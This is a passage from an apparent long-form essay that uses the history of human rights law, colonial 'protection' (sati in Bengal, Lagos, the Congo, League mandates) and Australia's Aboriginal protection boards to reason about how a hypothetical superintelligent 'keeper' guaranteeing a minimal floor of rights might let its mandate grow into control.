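- The Court is not a "fourth instance", a further court of appeal that corrects ordinary mistakes by national judges.
- The margin of appreciation is the room that states have to apply a right in different ways.

The margin can make a difference. In *Hatton v. United Kingdom* (2003), people living near Heathrow complained that night flights kept them awake, and the Court largely left it to the British government to balance their sleep against the economy. Protocol 15, an amendment in force since August 2021, added subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation to the Convention's preamble.

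But the judges decide how wide the margin is, and they usually narrow it where European states have come to agree. The margin therefore gives the least protection to a community that stands alone, which is the kind a world of many islands is supposed to make room for.

### Governments push back

In May 2025 Italy and Denmark published an open letter criticising the Court's rulings on migrants. Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined them, according to Stranieri in Italia's *Migrazione, intesa al Consiglio d’Europa* (2026). Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure on European Court* quotes their complaint that the case law put "too many limits" on states' power to decide whom to expel.

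A later informal statement was more specific. Human Rights Consortium Scotland, which opposed it, summarises two of its demands. The first was that judges deciding whether a state may deport a foreign offender should give less weight to the offender's ties to the country and more to national security. The second was that Article 3, which bans ill-treatment, should apply only to the most serious cases. This would have partly reversed the ban's growth.

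Kanstinger (2026), in *Committee of Ministers*, recounts that ministers met in Strasbourg in December 2025 and that the foreign ministers of all 46 member states adopted a declaration by consensus in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026. They affirmed each state's right to control entry and residence, and endorsed "return hubs", centres in other countries for people whom a state wants to deport. The immigration law service EIN reports that, on Article 8, they said the Court should not replace a national court's careful balancing of interests with its own unless it has strong reasons.

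The governments that wanted the most change did not get all of it. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chișinău Declaration Between State Sovereignty and the protection of human rights* points out that the ministers reaffirmed the Court's independence and their own unconditional duty to obey its judgments. They also recalled that Article 3's ban on torture and ill-treatment is absolute, though Verfassungsblog (2026) finds an implicit request to narrow it in migration cases. Needleman (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, notes that the text is not legally binding but may carry political weight.

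The ministers also relied on the Court's own living-instrument doctrine, which holds that the meaning of the text changes with the times. They asked the Court to give proper consideration to "present-day conditions", an idea that lawyers normally use to argue for wider rights, as Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration* observes. The same doctrine can also narrow rights, so it leaves minimum protections open to political pressure in either direction.

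Narrowing the law is still slower than widening it, because a more cautious court makes fewer new demands but doesn't withdraw the old ones. The legal scholar Daniel Thym argues in Strasbourg Observers (2026) that the Court now seldom finds violations, but that national authorities and courts apply, every day, expansive rulings it made more than a decade ago.

European governments also had some leverage, because they had made the Convention and could amend it or leave. The British government was already arguing that the declaration would end talk of withdrawal, according to Verfassungsblog's *Shopping Lists and Steppingstones* (2026). Communities under a superintelligent keeper might have no comparable leverage over it.

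### Rights language in new fields

Campaigners now bring human rights into discussions of trade, corruption, technology and international sport. Often the right is an old one applied to new parties. For example, if Saltmere's ban on torture binds employers, innkeepers and parents as well as wardens, the keeper has a reason to watch the whole island and not just the cells.

The OpenGlobalRights essay *Saving human rights* warns that this extension can make problems harder to solve. It argues that climate and immigration policy require weighing costs against benefits, and that people who see their position as a right have less reason to compromise. Talk of companies' duties can also give governments an excuse to neglect their own. The essay on rights inflation replies that businesses plainly affect people's rights, that dangerous warming will harm the rights of millions, and that the Universal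 Declaration addressed every organ of society from the start.

Both points can be true. A factory that poisons a river harms people's health, but that alone doesn't settle whether a human rights body should regulate it. Likewise, a keeper could be right that something on Saltmere causes harm and still be the wrong authority to deal with it.

### Whether a longer list weakens the core

Worries about rights inflation are almost as old as the Universal Declaration. In 1967 the philosopher Maurice Cranston argued that its social and economic rights, such as the right to paid holidays, were not human rights. He thought that including them moved human rights from the morally compelling to the merely utopian. In his view, a real human right had to be universal, practicable and of paramount importance. James Griffin, in *On Human Rights* (2008), complained that there are hardly any criteria for using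 the term correctly. He proposed to ground human rights in what a person needs to choose and pursue a worthwhile life. More recently, the lawyer Hurst Hannum has warned that the success of human rights may undermine them, as advocates confuse their social agendas with rights that states have actually recognised.

These writers would list different rights as the core, and Cranston thought even the original 30 articles contained too much. Anyone who wants to return to the core first has to say which rights it included.

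Philip Alston thought the United Nations would never agree on a philosopher's criteria. In a 1984 article he reviewed proposed rights, including rights to tourism, sleep and disarmament, and called for procedural "quality control". He wanted the General Assembly to have each proposal studied and seek comments on it before proclaiming a new right. In 1986 the Assembly adopted similar but nonbinding guidelines in Resolution 41/120, under which new human rights treaties should be fundamental in character and precise enough to create identifiable duties. The mandate on international solidarity dates from 2005, and critics have objected that nobody can say who owes what to whom under it.

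Theilen's more basic criticism, in *The inflation of human rights*, is that the inflation objection has no criterion of its own for identifying which rights cause inflation. Anyone who wants to protect real rights from supposed ones needs some other theory to tell them apart. Limiting the objection to new rights does not help, because judges can reach much the same result by reading an old right more widely, as *KlimaSeniorinnen* shows. A procedure like Alston's does not solve the problem either, since someone has to decide which body's procedure counts.

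Theilen argues that, in practice, people direct the objection mostly at welfare rights and other claims that would greatly change society. The objection favours free markets and the status quo because it treats activists as a threat and existing institutions as gatekeepers. Theilen does not welcome every new right and agrees with several other objections to expansion, such as the worry that human rights language is poorly suited to some social problems.

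The UN votes support the point about criteria better than the point about markets. In 2011 the United States told the Human Rights Council that the Council was not technically competent to deal with foreign debt. In 2010 Russia, Libya and Pakistan argued for restraint over a proposal for an expert on freedom of assembly and association. They said that other bodies already covered the subject and that another mandate would take money from the rest. Governments of very different kinds tend to argue that the list is long enough when they dislike the proposed addition.

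So "keep the list short" is not a usable rule for a keeper. The keeper's designers need a reason for banning torture that does not also apply to the next twenty proposals, or they need to accept openly that it does. They also need to be able to defend ranking some rights above others. OpenGlobalRights' *The (mis)appropriation of human rights* lists the claim that some rights are more fundamental than others as one of eight warning signs that a government is misusing rights language. A minimal floor depends on the same claim, so honest designers would have to show that they are not using it to excuse everything they leave out.

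The objection also makes a factual claim, that adding rights weakens protection of the old ones, but the evidence for this is thin. *Human rights “inflation”* describes the alleged harms as serious but unproved. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* explains that scholars still disagree about whether the main treaties have any effect on governments, because it is very hard to separate cause from effect in observational data. One difficulty is that governments choose which treaties to join. If researchers struggle to show that a treaty against torture reduces torture, it will be even harder to show that a mandate on solidarity increases solidarity.

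Data on abuses don't clearly show a decline in protection either. Christopher Fariss, in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), examined records of torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. Raw scores showed little progress, but he argued that monitors had looked harder and judged more strictly over time. After correcting for this, he found that protection had improved since about 1980, while the lists of rights grew rapidly. Other political scientists dispute the correction. Even if it is right, protection might have improved faster with shorter lists.

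The longer lists have not obviously drawn attention away from the core rights. Freedman and Mchangama cite a small study in which Mchangama examined reports by Amnesty International, which formally treats all human rights as equally important. In the reports on ten major powers, 80% of the violations concerned civil and political rights and 8% concerned economic, social and cultural rights. For ten of the least developed countries, the figures were 86% and 4%.

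The better evidence for dilution concerns money and time. Freedman and Mchangama report that funding for the special procedures has not kept up with the number of mandates, and that governments face more requests for visits. The experts on foreign debt made fifteen country visits in thirteen years, while almost all the experts on civil and political rights make at least three a year. The debt mandate still uses staff and meeting time that could have gone to victims of torture.

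A superintelligent keeper could inspect every well on Saltmere without missing a night in the cells. The strongest practical argument against long lists would then be much weaker, though the objection that Saltmere no longer governs itself would remain. Longer lists might still weaken agreement, as the experiments on marginal cases of harm suggested, but nobody has shown that the ban on torture loses support when a treaty also covers holidays.

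### Claims for insiders and grounds for outsiders

How much a new right burdens a community depends largely on what outsiders may do when the community violates it. According to openDemocracy's *Twilight of human rights law*, the original idea was to identify a few very strong human interests whose disregard would justify foreign pressure. Most rights on today's long lists do not work that way.

A new UN expert on housing gives tenants someone to write to and a report to quote to their own government. This may embarrass officials, but they can refuse to let the expert visit and ignore the advice. The right mainly gives a country's own residents another claim to make, and they still have to win support for it within that country.

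*Having It Both Ways* disputes the view that human rights law is weak, noting that about a sixth of the world's people live under regional courts that routinely rule against states, even for minor violations. Poor countries may also face human rights conditions in trade and investment agreements, which they are seldom in a position to refuse. In both cases, a wider reading of a right gives outsiders more say over domestic law.

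Even in Strasbourg, though, a case usually begins with a complaint from someone affected, and the state chooses how to comply. In 1976, however, the complainant in *Tyrer* asked to withdraw, and the commission that then screened cases for the Court refused because the case raised general questions about the Convention. The islanders wanted to keep the birch, so the case went on without support from either them or the boy who had been birched. Letting complainants end their cases would have left an insider in control of the right, but it would also have let the authorities pressure him to drop the complaint.

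Armed intervention has a much narrower legal basis. *Saving human rights* stresses that human rights law itself does not authorise outsiders to use force. At a UN summit in 2005, governments endorsed a "responsibility to protect" but limited it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and left any use of force to the Security Council. Violating a right to paid holidays is therefore not legal grounds for invasion. Governments appeal to human rights more loosely when they want to go to war. Reason's *Paper Rights* (2014) describes rights as an extra argument, or excuse, for the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, and notes that most Western nations did nothing about the genocide in Rwanda.

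In the human system, then, enforcement is generally weakest for the longest lists of rights, and the strongest measures are reserved for the fewest grounds. Governments may well have accepted so many rights because most could not be enforced against them. *International Law in the Post-Human Rights Era* proposes to make this division explicit by concentrating binding international law on a small core that protects peace and security. Human rights would advance through domestic and regional law, non-binding norms and regular reporting.

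A keeper with overwhelming power over every community would remove this division unless its designers built it in. Suppose Saltmere's floor gains a right to medical care. The right could allow a mother to take the wardens before the island's own judges when they turn her sick child away, which would give her a new claim and leave Saltmere running its own affairs. But if the same wording allowed the keeper to treat the child over the objections of the mother, the judges and the child, an outsider would control the island's medicine.

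## Colonial rule justified as protection

Empires are the closest historical match to a keeper with overwhelming power over the communities it protects. Many colonial governments said they ruled to protect their subjects, and some of the practices they stopped were terrible. Spanish theologians were arguing about this justification within fifty years of Columbus's first voyage.

### Rescue as a ground for conquest

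Francisco de Vitoria, who taught theology at Salamanca, wrote *On the American Indians* for the academic year 1537–8 and delivered it as a lecture in January 1539. He rejected several of the usual excuses for Spanish rule, including the claim that the Indians had freely accepted the King of Spain as their lord. Vitoria replied that they had accepted him in fear and ignorance, in front of armed men, and might not have understood what the Spaniards wanted.

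He did accept rescue as a lawful ground. In *The First Relectio*, an English text of the lecture, he argues that anyone may save innocent people from an unjust death, such as human sacrifice. He then takes the argument much further:

- Rescuers need not wait until someone is dragging a victim away. They can compel the whole people to give up the practice.
- If the people refuse, the Spaniards may go to war.
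- If nothing else will end the rites, the Spaniards may change the rulers and set up a new government.
- It makes no difference if all the Indians approve of the sacrifices and want no help, because they have no right to consign themselves or their children to death.

The argument moves from protecting one victim to justifying a new government, though the only act it forbids is still the killing of innocents. As in Libya, the protector's role grows because it may use stronger means. Each measure becomes lawful when a milder one fails, so the people who resist most lose the most independence.

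Vitoria feared that Spain's use of such arguments had already gone beyond what human and divine law allowed. He also discussed the broader argument that the Indians were so incapable of governing themselves that Spain could rule them as it would rule orphaned children. He neither affirmed nor entirely condemned this argument, but insisted that any such rule must serve the Indians' welfare and not merely Spanish profit. Yet he concluded that so many Indians had converted that the king could not lawfully abandon the administration of their lands. Spain's presence had created a group of people who needed its protection, which gave it a reason to stay.

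The best-known reply to the argument from rescue came from Bartolomé de las Casas, the bishop of Chiapa, who debated the wars of conquest with the scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda at Valladolid in 1550–51. Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023) translate the exchange in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*. Las Casas had argued that a war to save innocent people from sacrifice would kill more innocent people than it saved. Sepúlveda claimed in response that the Aztecs and their neighbours had sacrificed more than 20,000 people a year, so thirty years of Spanish rule had spared 600,000.

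Las Casas said the true figure was below fifty a year, since the Spaniards would not otherwise have found the country so full of people. He claimed that twenty million had died since the Spaniards came. His *Brevissima Relacion* put the deaths at more than twelve million and probably more than fifteen. Neither man had reliable numbers. Historians accept that the population collapsed, though European diseases caused most of the deaths.

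His reasoning does not depend on those totals. He allowed that an army in a just war may storm a fortress with children inside, but only if it cannot win otherwise. If it has another way to win, it is guilty of the children's deaths. Preaching could end human sacrifice, so in his view the conquest failed this test. He also argued that people who sincerely take their idols for the true God are bound to defend them, and have no reason to believe preachers who arrive with plunderers.

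Las Casas wanted the Indians to become Christians, and he accepted Spanish sovereignty over them if it rested on peaceful preaching. He disagreed with Sepúlveda mostly about means. A superintelligence that could free every captive without hurting a bystander would therefore pass his test of the lesser evil, but it would still have to deal with people who experienced the rescue as an attack on their god.

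### Bengal: a ban that stayed fairly narrow

By the 1820s the East India Company, a British trading company, governed Bengal and had promised to leave its subjects' religions alone. Sati, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre, killed hundreds of women a year, and earlier attempts to discourage it had failed.

The governor-general, Lord William Bentinck, set out his reasons for a ban in *Bentinck's Minute on Sati*, dated 8 November 1829. He thought official interference so far had done more harm than good, because it gave the ceremony a sort of approval. Officials could probably have ended sati through informal pressure, which would have been quieter and easier to reverse. Bentinck rejected this approach because Parliament required him to govern by law.

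He also weighed the widows' lives against British power. He had been governor of Madras in 1806, when a supposed insult to religious customs set off a mutiny at Vellore. He wrote that if a ban endangered the empire, it would also endanger improvements for millions that only British supremacy could bring, and that this might be the greater evil. He went ahead with the ban because he concluded that the risk was small. A protector who reasons this way can abandon any particular protection to preserve his own power and still feel that he has acted humanely.

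The regulation of 4 December 1829 made anyone who helped to burn a widow guilty of culpable homicide, even if she had asked for help. Courts could impose the death penalty if someone had forced or drugged her. The ban therefore covered any widow who had chosen freely, which makes it partly a case of hard paternalism. But a magistrate could hardly have found out what a grieving widow wanted while her relatives stood around the pyre.

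Many local people supported the ban. BBC's *Sati* reports that 300 eminent Hindus, led by the reformer Rammohun Roy, thanked Bentinck for it, although leading Indian reformers had recommended a more gradual approach. Orthodox Hindus in Calcutta were appalled. Their petition of January 1830, reproduced in World History Commons' *Sati*, called sati a voluntary sacrifice and a high privilege. Bentinck's regulation had declared that Hinduism did not require sati. The petitioners answered that only learned Brahmins and holy teachers should interpret their sacred books. They also warned that Hindus would see the ban as the signal for "an universal attack upon all we revere". The Privy Council in London, the highest court for the colonies, upheld the ban in 1832.

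The petitioners had some reason to fear a precedent, since Bentinck had relied on one himself. The News Minute's *The unapologetic combativeness of 1829 Sati regulation* says he cited an 1817 rule that ended Brahmins' exemption from the death penalty. That rule overrode Hindu scripture to allow Brahmins to be executed, and by the same reasoning the government could override scripture to save widows.

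More laws followed. In 1850 the government let Hindus who had lost their caste or left their religion inherit family property, which helped Christian converts among others. In 1856 it allowed all Hindu widows to remarry. These laws extended official power from funeral pyres to inheritance and marriage, though the second did not require any widow to remarry.

British policy changed after a rebellion in 1857, which began among Indian soldiers and nearly ended British rule in northern India. The Crown took over from the Company, and in the proclamation of 1858, printed in Papers Past's *India*, Queen Victoria disclaimed "the right and the desire to impose our convictions" on her subjects and ordered officials not to interfere with their religion. The promise affected criminal law. Manoj Mitta's legal history of caste, cited in the BBC article, shows that a new penal code in 1862 reduced the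 crime of sati from homicide to abetting suicide and let defendants plead that the widow had consented. The proclamation also promised not to extend British territory in India, but Britain annexed Upper Burma in 1886 and governed it as part of India.

The next major intervention followed the death of Phulmoni Dossee, a girl of about eleven, in Calcutta in 1889. She died of injuries from forced sex with her adult husband. The age of consent was ten, even within marriage, so rape law did not protect her. *The Autoptic Child* quotes Andrew Scoble, the government's law member, who wrote that feeling over the case offered "a good opportunity" to raise the age to twelve. The change became law on 19 March 1891. Scoble said he wanted to protect girls who had not reached puberty, but doctors agreed little on when puberty came, and the law set an age instead. This limit was arbitrary for any particular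 girl, but much harder to stretch.

Opponents said that the law broke the promise of 1858. In *Speech Defending an Increased Age of Consent in India*, given at a meeting of Hindu supporters in Bombay, Yajnik replied that scholars disagreed about whether scripture fixed a time for consummation. He added that the law would produce "a manlier race", an aim that had little to do with protecting girls. The child-protection law also led to a sedition trial. DAKSH's *India's First Sedition Trial and Age of Consent* describes how the government prosecuted a newspaper, *Bangobashi*, over its attacks on the law. Yet COVE's *Age of Consent Act 1891* notes that officials did not enforce the age limit regularly, and a law against child marriage itself came only in 1929.

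The East India Company came to India to trade and collect taxes, so British rule as a whole did not grow out of a mission to protect. The ban on sati, however, was sincere and stayed fairly narrow. Later family laws came slowly, each with its own Indian supporters, and the broad attack on Indian customs that some had feared never came, in large part because the government was afraid of another revolt. A protector with nothing to fear from its subjects would lack that restraint.

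### Lagos: drift with a profit

In the first half of the nineteenth century, Lagos was one of the busiest slave ports in West Africa. Britain had abolished its own slave trade in 1807, and its navy was trying to stop other countries' slave trading. When Kosoko, the ruler of Lagos, refused to sign a treaty against the trade, his exiled uncle Akitoye offered to end it in return for British help. In December 1851 the Royal Navy bombarded the town, drove Kosoko out and put Akitoye on the throne.

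Britain's original purpose in Lagos was to stop the export of slaves. But the treaty that Akitoye signed on 1 January 1852 also banned human sacrifice, opened Lagos to British trade and protected missionaries. A British consul moved in and became deeply involved in local politics. When Akitoye died in 1853, the consul backed Akitoye's son Dosunmu as successor. Meanwhile, European merchants built a profitable palm oil business.

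By 1861 British ministers thought Dosunmu too weak to keep the slave trade from returning. Lord John Russell, the foreign secretary, wrote that Britain needed to occupy Lagos permanently to suppress the trade, and that this would also help lawful commerce. That August, with a British warship in the lagoon, Dosunmu signed Lagos away in exchange for a pension. The treaty's stated reasons were to protect the inhabitants and end the slave trade. Dosunmu and his chiefs soon protested that they had acted under threat.

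The attack of 1851 largely ended the export of slaves from Lagos, and its main beneficiaries were the people who would otherwise have been shipped across the Atlantic. The annexation did more for merchants, who wanted secure property and enforceable debts, than for slaves inside Lagos. Kristin Mann shows in *Slavery and the Birth of an African City* (2007) that British officials moved cautiously against local slavery, partly because the palm-oil trade depended on slave labour.

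Britain seems to have drifted into ruling Lagos, pushed along by commercial interests. It annexed the town nearly ten years after bombarding it, a delay that would have been unnecessary if it had planned conquest from the start. At each stage officials could honestly say that the last measure had left the job unfinished, but they noticed this much more readily when finishing the job also helped British trade.

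### The Congo: protection as a pretext

Fourteen governments, none of them African, met in Berlin in 1884–85 to agree rules for trade and new claims in Africa. In Article 6 of the resulting Berlin Act, they promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to improve their moral and material well-being, and to help suppress slavery. King Leopold II of Belgium had presented his private venture in the Congo as a humanitarian project. The powers recognised it as a state, which he ruled personally rather than on behalf of Belgium.

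Leopold's government soon claimed all land it considered vacant, including forests where people hunted and gathered food. In the early 1890s it reserved most of the rubber and ivory for itself and a few favoured companies. Agents then forced villagers to collect rubber as a tax. If a village fell short, soldiers took hostages, burned houses and killed people. They often cut off hands to account for the bullets they had used.

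The humanitarian purpose was useful to Leopold throughout. The Berlin Act had forbidden import duties in the Congo, but an anti-slavery conference in Brussels allowed them in 1890 because he said he needed money to fight slave traders. His forces did defeat the powerful Swahili and Arab traders of the eastern Congo a few years later, but they also took over the region's ivory.

Missionaries and the campaigner E. D. Morel publicised the abuses. In May 1903 the House of Commons, citing the guarantees given at Berlin, asked the British government to consult the other powers. Roger Casement, the British consul, travelled up the river that summer and collected testimony from villagers. The government published his report in early 1904. A commission that Leopold appointed confirmed much of it in 1905, and Belgium took the colony from him in 1908.

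The evidence that protection was a pretext is unusually strong here. In 1877, years before the Berlin conference, Leopold wrote privately that he wanted a slice of "this magnificent African cake". Some of the diplomats who drafted Article 6 may have meant it, but they gave nobody the job of inspecting the Congo or punishing violations. The article did nothing for the villagers for almost twenty years, then finally helped by giving foreign critics a legal reason to complain.

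### Mill on barbarians and Mormons

By then supporters of empire commonly spoke of a civilizing mission, the idea that more advanced nations had a right or duty to rule others to improve them. This goes well beyond rescue. The task of stopping widow-burning is complete when the practice ends, but a government trying to civilize people can always find something else to improve.

Mill, who worked for the East India Company from 1823 to 1858, accepted a version of the idea. In *On Liberty* he called despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided it aimed to improve them and succeeded. His harm principle applied only once people could improve through free and equal discussion.

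Later in the same book, Mill considered the Mormons of Utah, who practised polygamy. He strongly disapproved of it because he thought it bound women to an unequal bargain. But when a writer of the time proposed a "civilizade" to end it, Mill answered that he was "not aware that any community has a right to force another to be civilised". He thought outsiders could do no more than send missionaries to argue against the custom, so long as the people who suffered under it did not ask for outside help and those who disliked it were free to leave.

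Mill could reply that the Mormons came from a society already capable of discussion, and had moved to a remote place to live as they wished. But his exclusion of India looks weak by that test. Roy and the orthodox petitioners argued about sati by citing scripture, custom and Acts of Parliament, which is free discussion whatever the merits of their arguments. The larger difficulty is that the despot decides who counts as a barbarian and when they have improved enough to govern themselves. A superintelligence might sincerely judge that no human community could discuss anything with it as an equal.

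### The League mandates

After the First World War, the victors had to decide what to do with Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab lands. Article 22 of the Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations, called the well-being of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilisation". It gave their tutelage to "advanced nations", which would govern their territories as mandates under League supervision.

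The League divided its mandates into three classes. Class A, the only one with anything like a promise of independence, covered former Ottoman territories such as Iraq and Syria, which the League provisionally recognised as independent nations in need of advice. Class B covered most of the German colonies in tropical Africa, where the governing power had to guarantee freedom of conscience and prohibit abuses such as the slave trade. Class C covered South West Africa and various Pacific islands, which the governing powers could administer as part of their own territory.

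Leopold had been accountable to nobody for carrying out Article 6. Governments that held mandates had to send the League an annual report, and a Permanent Mandates Commission questioned their officials about it. Most of the commission's members came from countries without mandates. Inhabitants could petition it, but only through the government they were complaining about. The commission did not inspect the territories and could not punish anyone.

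An early test came in 1922, when South African forces bombed the Bondelswarts and killed about a hundred of them. The Bondelswarts, a people in South West Africa, had resisted a heavy tax on dogs. The commission investigated and criticised South Africa's conduct, but the government faced no penalty. Susan Pedersen finds in *The Guardians* (2015) that the mandates were generally no better governed than ordinary colonies. She argues that the system did make imperial governments defend their conduct in public, in terms that their critics could use against them.

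The legal status of League of Nations mandates sometimes mattered a great deal later. Iraq became formally independent in 1932, though Britain kept air bases there. After the Second World War, South Africa wanted to annex South West Africa and denied that the UN had inherited the League's authority over the territory. Because South Africa held it only as a mandate, its opponents could challenge it in law, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that its continued presence was illegal. The territory became independent as Namibia in 1990. International supervision had barely restrained how South Africa governed the territory, but it had prevented South Africa from becoming its legal owner.

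### Who spoke for the protected

Critics of colonial protection have examined whose views counted. Mani argues in *Contentious Traditions* that the women who burned were marginal to the debate on sati. In Mani's account, officials, missionaries and Indian men were really arguing about what Hindu tradition was and what a colonial state should do. According to the University of Nottingham, nobody consulted the women most likely to be affected.

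In *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988), whose title uses "subaltern" for people with no access to power, Spivak called the status of the British abolition of widow burning "extraordinarily paradoxical". She summed up the British account as "white men are saving brown women from brown men", and the orthodox reply as a claim that the women wanted to die. In both accounts, someone else spoke for the widow. Spivak said in her later *Critique of Postcolonial Reason* that she was not blaming the colonial authorities for the silencing she described. Her despair came from the case of a young woman whose own family had failed to understand why she killed herself.

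In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), the legal scholar Antony Anghie argues more broadly that Europeans set a standard, found that others fell short of it and treated the gap as a reason to govern them. Mantilla (2021) recounts how earlier scholars praised Vitoria as the founder of an international law that could be just to nations of different civilisations. Anghie is more critical. In his reading, Vitoria granted that the Indians had reason and therefore held them to a law binding on all peoples, but that law gave Spaniards the right to travel, trade and preach in America. If the Indians kept them out, they broke the law and Spain could go to war. Anghie finds the same pattern in the mandates.

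Anghie's reading fits much of the lecture, although Vitoria also said that the Indians had good reason to fear armed strangers, and that if they attacked out of that fear, the Spaniards could only defend themselves. The reading poses a problem for any universal floor, because someone has to write even a short list of protections, and Saltmere's people would want to know who had written theirs.

None of this shows that Bentinck should have allowed sati to continue. The widows' silence weakens the orthodox petitioners' case at least as much as his, and a ban gave women who wanted to live a better chance of doing so. Ramsahoye treats sati as a moral catastrophe that isolation had preserved until the practice was ended, but warns that the same kind of contact between societies could lock the whole world into one set of values.

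Women also sometimes spoke for themselves. Rukhmabai, whose case over her own child marriage became famous in the 1880s, attacked the custom in letters to *The Times of India*. Singh notes in *Rukhmabai and Age of Consent Debates* that many historians think the response to her helped bring about the law of 1891.

Support for the ban on sati also outlasted the empire. In 1987, after a teenage widow named Roop Kanwar burned to death in Rajasthan, India's elected parliament passed a law that brought back the death penalty for abetting sati. Its preamble borrowed from Bentinck's regulation. The law also made it a crime to glorify sati, which extended the ban to speech that Bentinck's regulation had not covered.

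## Australia's Protectors of Aborigines and the Northern Territory intervention

Australian governments have claimed to protect Aboriginal people for nearly two centuries, under a long series of laws. The mandate began as a plan to defend them from settlers. Within eighty years, official protectors could tell Aboriginal people where to live, control their wages and take away their children.

### Protectors with little power

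After Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire, the abolitionist MP Thomas Fowell Buxton turned his attention to settlers' violence against the peoples whose land they took. He chaired a House of Commons committee, which reported in 1837. Its first suggestion, according to Towards Truth's *Report of the Parliamentary Select Committee on Aboriginal Tribes (British Settlements)*, was to make the executive responsible for protection. The committee did not trust colonial legislatures with the task because they represented settlers, who were one side in the dispute.

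The Colonial Office tried the idea in Port Phillip, the district around Melbourne, where in 1838 it appointed a chief protector, George Augustus Robinson, and four assistants. eMelbourne's *Port Phillip Protectorate* lists their duties as travelling with Aboriginal groups, learning their languages, setting up schools for them and speaking for them in court. According to Nettlebeck's *Protection Regimes* (2022), Australia's protectors were also magistrates, who could investigate violence and start prosecutions. But from the outset they were also expected to train Aboriginal people in the "arts" of settler society, a local version of the civilizing mission.

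The protectors did little to reduce the violence. They were too few to stand up to the sheep farmers, and settlers kept quiet about attacks. Courts at first would not hear Aboriginal witnesses, and when they later did, settler juries were prejudiced against them. Equality before the law mostly meant that Aboriginal people faced prosecution more often for attacking settlers. In Port Phillip the protectors tried to gather people on government stations, where they could live as Christian farmers away from settlers. The office closed in 1849.

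The protectors found it easier to move the victims than to restrain the attackers. A keeper that could not control Saltmere's wardens might similarly take the prisoners into a building of its own. It would then have to feed them, keep order among them and decide when they could leave. A superintelligent keeper could presumably restrain the wardens, so it would have less excuse for running people's lives to keep them safe.

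### Victoria: residence, work and marriage

Port Phillip became the colony of Victoria in 1851. The colony set up a board in 1860 to watch over Aboriginal interests, and by 1869 about half of its Aboriginal population lived on missions or reserves, according to OERu's *Protection Acts*. That year Parliament gave the board legal authority. The Victorian Parliament's *Aboriginal Protection Act 1869 (Vic)* is only three pages long, but it let the governor make regulations on:

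- where any Aboriginal person or tribe had to live
- the terms on which they could work for Europeans, and certificates for those who wanted to earn their own living
- how to divide their earnings among them
- the care, custody and education of their children

Under Victoria's Aboriginal Protection Act 1869, anyone who sheltered an Aboriginal person without a certificate or a work contract could be fined up to £20, except in an emergency. The Act does not mention marriage, but Documenting Democracy's *Aboriginal Protection Act 1869 (Vic)* describes how the board's powers grew into control over whom people could associate with and marry. One likely route to control over marriage was residence, since a board that decides who may live on a reserve can decide whether a couple may live together. As with "all necessary measures" in Libya, the wording was so open that the mandate could grow a long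 way without amendment.

The people on the reserves objected, and at Coranderrk, a station north-east of Melbourne, their protests led to an official inquiry. Several of its members wrote in the *Coranderrk Aboriginal Station Report* of 1882 that residents complained "with unanimity" that the board, its inspector and the manager had no sympathy with them. These members also noted the residents' attachment to the place, where more than a hundred of their people were buried.

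Politicians were more worried about cost. In October 1886, the Victorian Parliament's *The Aborigines* records, one member argued that spending should be falling, since the Aboriginal race was dying out. Alfred Deakin, the chief secretary and a future prime minister, had introduced a bill that June to move people of mixed descent off the reserves. The law called them "half-castes", a term now considered offensive. In the very short debate that December, recorded in the Victorian Parliament's *Aborigines Protection Law Amendment Bill*, Deakin called the measure "the Bill of the board" and said it would gradually relieve the state of the cost of maintaining these people. Those in need would get rations for three more years, clothing for five and blankets for seven.

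Members struck out some harsh clauses, including one that would have allowed able-bodied people of mixed descent to be jailed for up to a year if they were found living with Aboriginal people and could not account for themselves. Two members objected to the haste, but the bill passed its remaining stages in one sitting.

The Act changed the legal definition of "aboriginal" to exclude most people of mixed descent under 35. Sharp (2024), in *The 1886 Legislation*, disputes Deakin's claim that he was only carrying out the board's wishes. Sharp, Deakin's great-grandson, says the board had asked for younger, able-bodied people to "be told" to leave, but never asked for a law declaring them not Aboriginal. He believes Deakin wanted the number of Aboriginal people to fall. The drafts Sharp describes show the definition narrowing, but his account of Deakin's motive is mostly inference.

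The new definition split families. Bessy and Donald Cameron, who lived on the reserve at Ramahyuck, had to fight to stay together. The Yoorrook Justice Commission (2025), a Victorian truth-telling inquiry, recorded that the mother of Aunty Alma Thorpe, an Aboriginal elder, had to leave the Framlingham reserve at fourteen.

On Saltmere, covering more kinds of beings gave the keeper more power. In Victoria, narrowing the definition of who was covered didn't free people, because the state had already made them dependent on the reserves and then shut them out. When a more sympathetic premier, John Murray, wanted to help people of mixed descent again, he did it through the *Aborigines Act 1910 (Vic)*, whose stated purpose was "to extend the powers of the Board".

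### New South Wales: the board as parent

New South Wales also had a protection board, which had no statutory power until 1909, according to Research Data Australia. The NSW Parliament's *Aborigines Protection Act, 1909* (1909) put the head of police in charge of the board and gave it a duty of "general supervision and care over all matters affecting the interests and welfare of aborigines", which, like the civilizing mission, was too broad ever to be finished.

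The board could order Aboriginal people to camp further from towns and expel from a reserve anyone it thought should be earning a living elsewhere. It could also apprentice children to employers. At first it had to follow the ordinary apprenticeship law, which required parents' consent.

The board wanted more power over children. Towards Truth's *'Protection' and assimilation era child removals 1909-1968* quotes the board's complaint that the difficulty of proving neglect could be "insurmountable" where children were "fairly clothed and fed". The board concluded that the test was too strict, though a court might have found that such children were not neglected.

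The NSW Parliament's *Aborigines Protection Amending Act, 1915* (1915) gave the Aborigines Protection Board the power it had sought. The Board could now take custody of any Aboriginal child if it was satisfied, "after due inquiry", that this was in the interest of the child's "moral or physical welfare". The colonial secretary called the change "a machinery measure", meaning an administrative one. Patrick McGarry, one of three members who voted against it, said it meant stealing children from their parents.

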